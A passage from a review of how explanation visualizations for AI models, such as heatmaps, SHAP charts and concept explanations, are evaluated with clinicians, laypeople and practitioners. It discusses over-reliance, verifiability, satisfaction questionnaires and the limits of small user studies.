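Some developers now restrict when doctors see heatmaps. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a 2025 system that shows them only if the model detects disease, so doctors don't see them for healthy eyes that the model classifies correctly. The system also replaces the coloured overlay with circles around the areas that mattered most. When the model wrongly detects disease, the doctor still sees the wrong answer with circles that seem to support it.

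Most of the other studies of medical experts in Müller's review found that explanations did not help compared with having none. In one, heatmaps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but heatmaps shown with the model's predictions and confidence scores did. In another, on bone fractures, the best design depended on the radiologist's experience. More experienced radiologists gained more from finely detailed heatmaps than from coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with a conventional heatmap than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present.

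Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*). They conclude that heatmaps and similar explanations often improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions is less clear. Explanations based on examples or concepts were linked to improvements in both, but only in some studies.

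One experiment in the review separates the effect of the heatmap from that of the model. The 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's output, and 88.5% with the output and a heatmap, so the output added 5.2 points and the heatmap only 0.8 more.

Some recent studies report larger benefits, but their designs make the results hard to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Because the reading with heatmaps always came second, practice or memory could explain some or all of the improvement.

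In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors looked for air trapped around the lungs in chest X-rays, first without help and immediately afterwards with AI heatmaps. This design can show whether the software helps, which is what a hospital needs to know, but not whether doctors gain anything from the heatmaps beyond learning what the AI has detected.

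*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025) advised six radiologists to be wary of the model if the heatmap extended beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue. With the model's help, one senior radiologist's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8%, while the model alone reached 87.3%. Such advice could make heatmaps more useful, but the study had no comparison group that used the model without it. The rule could also lead radiologists to distrust a model that correctly uses signs of disease in the surrounding tissue.

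Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and all three of these reader studies would get that rating.

### When people rely on the model too much

Over-reliance is one of the main reasons explanations can make decisions worse. In the food experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 out of 5) than those who saw only its recommendations (3.17). Extra trust helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, an explanation can raise the person's accuracy simply by leading them to agree with the AI more often.

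Heatmaps can also lead people to trust the wrong outputs. Müller describes a study in which heatmaps made people more likely to accept the AI's low-confidence answers and less likely to accept its high-confidence ones. Good explanations can mislead people too. In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, experts were more likely to give up a correct answer if the example photographs matched the AI's mistake.

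Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out a weakness in the usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting an output that turns out to be wrong. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both applicants will repay, but only one does. By the usual definition, it was appropriate to follow the AI only for the applicant who repaid, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate if the AI was *expected* to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. This definition is fairer to the decision-maker but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well the AI and the person would each do on a particular case.

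### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a path.

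Being able to check answers makes even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and work out the rest themselves:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Most explanation pictures don't offer such a check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and story but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting looks reasonable and may well be faithful, but a reader who looks only at the highlighted words can't discover the mistake. Highlighting works better for a factual question. If the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a supporting sentence in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the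 answer at once.

An explanation can also reveal a flaw in how a model reached its answer without showing whether the answer is correct. If a heatmap marks something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt a diagnosis of lung cancer. But the diagnosis might still be correct, so the doctor has to start over.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies.

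| Could people verify the answer? | Complementary performance | No complementary performance | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases, people working with the AI did better than either would have done alone, whether or not they saw explanations.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the boundary isn't always obvious. They put similar training images in the "no" row, yet similar photographs in the leaf experiment seem to have let people check the classifier's answers very well. HIVE is also in the "no" row, although it didn't measure how people would do without explanations. None of the five successes used a heatmap or a chart of feature importance. One used paths through a maze, and the other four used text to help people answer questions.

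The leaf experiment, which isn't in the table, fits the theory if the photographs count as a way of checking. So does the food experiment, where photographs of similar meals helped people catch the AI's mistakes. The hotel searches suggest that an explanation probably also has to make checking easier than it already is. People there could verify a match without the heatmap, so it saved them no work.

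Fok and Weld also say that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. If an AI draws a valid path through the maze, the path proves the answer even if the AI found it in some other way. This argument is convincing for mazes, but few real decisions come with a proof. When people can't confirm an answer directly, they may have to judge whether the model's reasons are sound, and an unfaithful explanation would give them the wrong reasons. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI is good at over time. Their theory also doesn't cover the studies in which people learned from heatmaps to classify images by themselves.

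The theory suggests that medical heatmaps should help more when the model finds something than when it finds nothing. If a heatmap marks a suspected fracture, the radiologist can check that spot and may be able to confirm it. If the model finds nothing, no highlighted spot can prove that the bone is intact, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image. The maze has the same limitation, because a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through. The retinopathy results partly fit this prediction, since the heatmaps helped when disease was present. But they made the specialists' decisions worse when it was absent, which suggests that the specialists sometimes took a highlighted spot as confirmation without checking it.

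## Ratings, interviews and studies of practitioners

Many researchers evaluate an explanation visualization by asking people what they think of it or watching them work with it, rather than by testing whether it improves their decisions. Questionnaires take a few minutes and work for almost any visualization, and interviews can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

The drawback is that people are poor judges of how much a picture has taught them. In Kaufman and colleagues' loan experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to their comprehension. Participants in studies by Labarta and colleagues and by Baer and colleagues were often more confident than their answers justified, and the decision-makers in Buçinca and colleagues' study preferred the explanation that helped them less. Müller adds that heatmaps often increase the trust people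 report without improving how well they work with the AI.

### What people rate

Hoffman and colleagues proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as how far users *feel* that they understand the system. After seeing an explanation, people rate how strongly they agree with statements about it, for example that it has enough detail, seems complete and is useful.

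Hoffman and colleagues also drew on accuracy and trustworthiness when writing the statements. Readers can't check whether an explanation is faithful, so a high accuracy rating is evidence only that it is plausible. Researchers who didn't build the system are supposed to complete a separate checklist on the explanation's "goodness".

*PREVis* (2024) offers a questionnaire about the drawing itself. It has 11 statements and can be used for any data visualization. The statements cover four aspects of how readable people find a chart:

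- **Understandability:** whether they find it easy to see how the chart works.
- **Layout clarity:** whether it looks tidy or cluttered.
- **Data values:** whether they can read off particular values, such as the length of one bar.
- **Data patterns:** whether they can see patterns, such as a few features that stand out.

Separate scores could help a designer see what to fix. For example, a heatmap might score well on patterns but badly on values, because exact amounts are hard to read from colour. But the ratings cannot reveal a misreading that the reader hasn't noticed. Someone who wrongly thinks a SHAP bar shows the effect of adding a room may still rate the chart as easy to read.

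### Why a consistent questionnaire can still mislead

A questionnaire is reliable, in the sense of being internally consistent, if people who agree with one of its statements tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, it depends on the number of statements and the average correlation between them. For seven statements with an average correlation of 0.5:

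alpha = (7 × 0.5) / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 0.875

Researchers usually consider an alpha above 0.7 or 0.8 good. But alpha would be just as high if all seven answers depended on how attractive the picture was. Hoffman and colleagues stress that a satisfaction scale must also be tested for validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Ratings of different qualities may largely reflect one overall impression. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of counterfactual explanations for 30 scenarios. Explanations that people found satisfying also tended to get high ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. People were most satisfied with explanations of moderate complexity. The other ratings may rise together because good explanations are good in several ways at once, or because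 people who like an explanation rate it as complete without knowing what it leaves out.

Some questionnaires have had little testing. The System Causability Scale, for example, has ten statements about how effective, efficient and satisfying explanations are. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), the Causability Scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

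Researchers also measure different things. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a 2024 review of 73 user studies, identified 30 components of a meaningful explanation. It grouped them by whether they concern the explanation's quality in its context, its contribution to the interaction between person and AI, or its contribution to their joint performance. Only 19 papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the review. If one study reports high satisfaction and another reports high trust, readers can't tell from those results which explanation people would have preferred.

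A common questionnaire would make such comparisons easier, but satisfaction ratings still wouldn't measure comprehension. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) treats the two as separate goals, so a study can detect an explanation that people like but don't understand.

### User studies in papers about heatmaps

Papers that introduce a heatmap method often include a small user study. How strongly the study supports the method depends on what participants had to do, as four papers from 2026 illustrate.

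*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) tests OSP, a correction for heatmaps that mark the wrong object. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) introduces a method that divides an image into simple shapes and estimates a SHAP value for each. *ConEx* presents a method that explains an image through named parts, such as "yellow beak". *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compares seven existing methods on paintings.

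| Study | People | Task | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilgiç and colleagues | 200 | Say which object a heatmap is about | Whether people can tell what the heatmap is meant to show |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | 43 | Name a partly hidden object, then choose the best heatmap | Object recognition, then plausibility |
| *ConEx* | 58 | Match a highlighted part to one of five groups of examples | Comprehension of the parts |
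| Schneider | 33 | Rank heatmaps by how well they fit regions the person has marked | Plausibility |

None of these tasks measures faithfulness.

### Finding the right object

OSP is for models such as CLIP, which score how well a phrase matches a picture. If a photograph shows a dog, a heatmap for "sheep" should be almost blank, but it often marks the dog. Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the lists of numbers with which the model represents words. Related words have similar lists, so some of the heatmap for "dog" leaks into the heatmap for "sheep". The average similarity between the names of two classes in the ImageNet photograph collection is 0.59, on a scale where 1 means identical. If "dog" and "sheep" have a similarity of 0.6, then:

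heatmap for "sheep" = 0.6 × heatmap for "dog" + a part specific to "sheep"

This equation assumes that the heatmap depends linearly on the numbers for the word. OSP removes what "sheep" has in common with a set of related words, then makes the heatmap from what is left.

In the user study, participants saw heatmaps for photographs that contained at least two kinds of object, without knowing which word had produced each heatmap. They chose which of two objects, if either, the model was focusing on and rated their confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated how well the heatmap helped them understand it. OSP improved their accuracy and both ratings.

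This evidence is useful to anyone who wants a heatmap to locate an object. But the "right answer" was the word the researchers had entered, not something they had measured about the model. If the dog raises the model's score for "sheep", a heatmap that marks the dog is faithful. Removing the mark would make the heatmap easier to understand but hide a confusion that a developer might want to know about.

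The paper's computed tests are only partly reassuring. OSP increased the gap between insertion and deletion scores (larger is better) from 0.59 to 2.60 for one heatmap method, but the gap stayed at about 6.6 for another, LeGrad.

### Recognizing objects and choosing favourites

In Prabhakaran and colleagues' main task, participants saw a heatmap beside a copy of the photograph that showed only the most important area, and identified the object from four classes or chose "not sure". The paper calls this forward simulation, although participants didn't predict the model's answer. A method could do well on this task by always revealing the most recognizable part of an object, even if the model had used the background.

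Participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy with the other two methods was 85.6% and 81.6%. People answered fastest with MorphoSHAP, which the paper takes as evidence that it had the lowest mental load, but the differences in time were not significant.

People then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two they thought gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. The paper reports that they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM, which had done best on the recognition task, in only 15.2%. The instructions told people to avoid heatmaps that were too broad, which probably counted against Grad-CAM's soft blobs.

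MorphoSHAP's most distinctive feature is that it can describe evidence in words, such as "a large elongated structure". The study compared only heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether these descriptions help anyone.

### Matching parts of an image

The *ConEx* study comes closest to measuring comprehension. Each explanation consisted of concepts, such as a type of beak or ear, each shown with ten typical examples. Participants saw a new image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five in the same class.

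| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

ACE and MCD are older methods that find concepts without starting from words. Participants recognized more of MCD's concepts than ACE's but matched fewer of them correctly, so a concept can look familiar without being easy to tell apart from others. The matching scores are hard to compare with chance because participants could select up to three of the five candidates.

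Participants also described each recognizable concept in one or two words. Their descriptions of the same concept were more alike for ConEx than for the other methods. This is partly because ConEx starts with a list of attributes written by a language model and keeps those that software can find in the images, so its concepts should be easy to put into words. The study shows that people can understand the concepts, but other tests are needed to show that the model being explained uses them.

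### Ranking heatmaps of paintings

Schneider set out to measure plausibility. Students at two German universities used a mouse to mark where they saw something in a painting, such as a snake or the Virgin Mary. They then ranked seven heatmaps from CLIP by how well they matched these marks. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM generally ranked highest, while Grad-CAM was among the lowest.

How much people agreed depended on what they were looking for. Schneider measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no overall agreement. It reached 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake in a painting of Adam and Eve. Agreement was low for "lustful", which has no obvious location.

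The participants' marks were sometimes wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many people also marked two other mourning women as the Virgin Mary, so a heatmap that picked out only the Virgin could have lost points even though it was correct. The heatmaps for "thief" in a crucifixion scene were inconsistent, and Schneider suspects that CLIP has no clear visual representation of a thief in this setting. If so, a vague heatmap would accurately reflect the model, but people would probably rank it low.

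### What data scientists and developers do with the pictures

Most participants in the experiments on charts were laypeople. *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, gives little evidence that professionals read the same charts better. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

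Developers can misread heatmaps too. Balayn and colleagues studied people looking for faults in image classifiers, and Müller cites their work as evidence that heatmaps can mislead people about which features matter.

Watching people work is a good way to discover such errors, because a researcher can ask what someone thinks a bar or a red patch means. A multiple-choice test can only detect the misunderstandings its author has thought of. But observational studies can't show how much a different chart would help unless some participants use it.

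Even a very small study can uncover a common problem. Suppose 30% of users would misunderstand some part of a display. The chance that at least one of three participants does so is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

With 16 participants, the chance is more than 99%. Small studies are much worse at showing how common a problem is. If one of three participants has trouble, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would have trouble runs from about 1% to 91%.

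### Three experts and a display of disagreements

Explanation methods can contradict one another, and data scientists have said in interviews that they often see this at work. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows these contradictions in explanations of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

The display is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each range of its values. Red marks ranges that count towards a class, and blue marks ranges that count against it. Squares on top of the colours show how many of the model's if-then rules use each range. Users can compare grids from LIME and two versions of SHAP. In a model of credit risk, for example, all three methods agreed about the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

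Two visualization experts and a meteorologist tried the interface on a model that compares weather simulations with observations of ice in clouds. They thought aloud, answered questions and rated several statements. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the display would help them avoid overtrusting a model. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

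The experts' agreement about over-trust is a forecast of their own behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to show people some wrong predictions and see whether they accepted fewer of them with the display than without it.

The sessions were more useful for showing what was hard to understand. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods, had trouble connecting the rules with the colours. This is a serious problem because the squares are easy to misread. A large square means that many rules mention a range of values, but those rules may apply to very few cases. In the weather model, the minimum height of a cloud event had large squares but mostly pale colours, so the model used it often, but it did not push predictions strongly towards any one class.

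The experts also wanted to compare the three classes side by side, so the researchers added a tab for this. Interviews work well for finding such improvements because a designer can act on a sensible request without knowing what percentage of users share it.

### Checking thousands of explanations

Professionals may also have to judge far more explanations than they can read. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners about how they do this. Those in industry said they almost always used automated judges to evaluate open-ended text, because they had little time and human ratings were usually impractical. One said, "In practice, we do not inspect every example." Several wanted to see the distribution of scores first, and then the examples behind it. Another wanted to know how the system reached each score.

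These interviews revealed a need that experiments on single heatmaps would probably have missed. Hossain and colleagues responded with ExCritique, a tool that charts three automated quality scores for thousands of explanations and lets users select examples by score. The explanations are written answers about photographs, so the charts show their quality rather than explaining the model.

Sixteen people used both ExCritique and a simpler, spreadsheet-style interface with the same kinds of information. They had ten minutes with each interface to find faulty explanations or questionable scores.

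| Average result | ExCritique | Spreadsheet-style interface |
|---|---|---|
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 |
| Possible problems found | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 69.7 | 72.5 |

Only the difference in the number of problems found was significant, and just barely (p = 0.04). The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about one and a half extra problems. Participants also felt they understood the quality of the explanations better with ExCritique, but they didn't trust the scores significantly more. The results may not apply to experienced developers, because 12 of the 16 participants were PhD students and only two were research scientists in industry.

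The most convincing finding is that participants noticed problems with the scores. One score measures how many of the relevant things in a photograph an explanation mentions. An explanation got full marks for mentioning both a cow and a sheep, although the model had wrongly called the animals' relationship symbiotic rather than competitive. Several participants also questioned whether the concepts behind this score were relevant. These examples show how a score can fail, but not how often it does.

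The count of problems is harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the problems were real. ExCritique may have helped people find more faults, or its unusual combinations of scores may have encouraged them to flag explanations that were fine. Hossain and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by planting known errors among correct explanations and counting both the errors people find and their false alarms.
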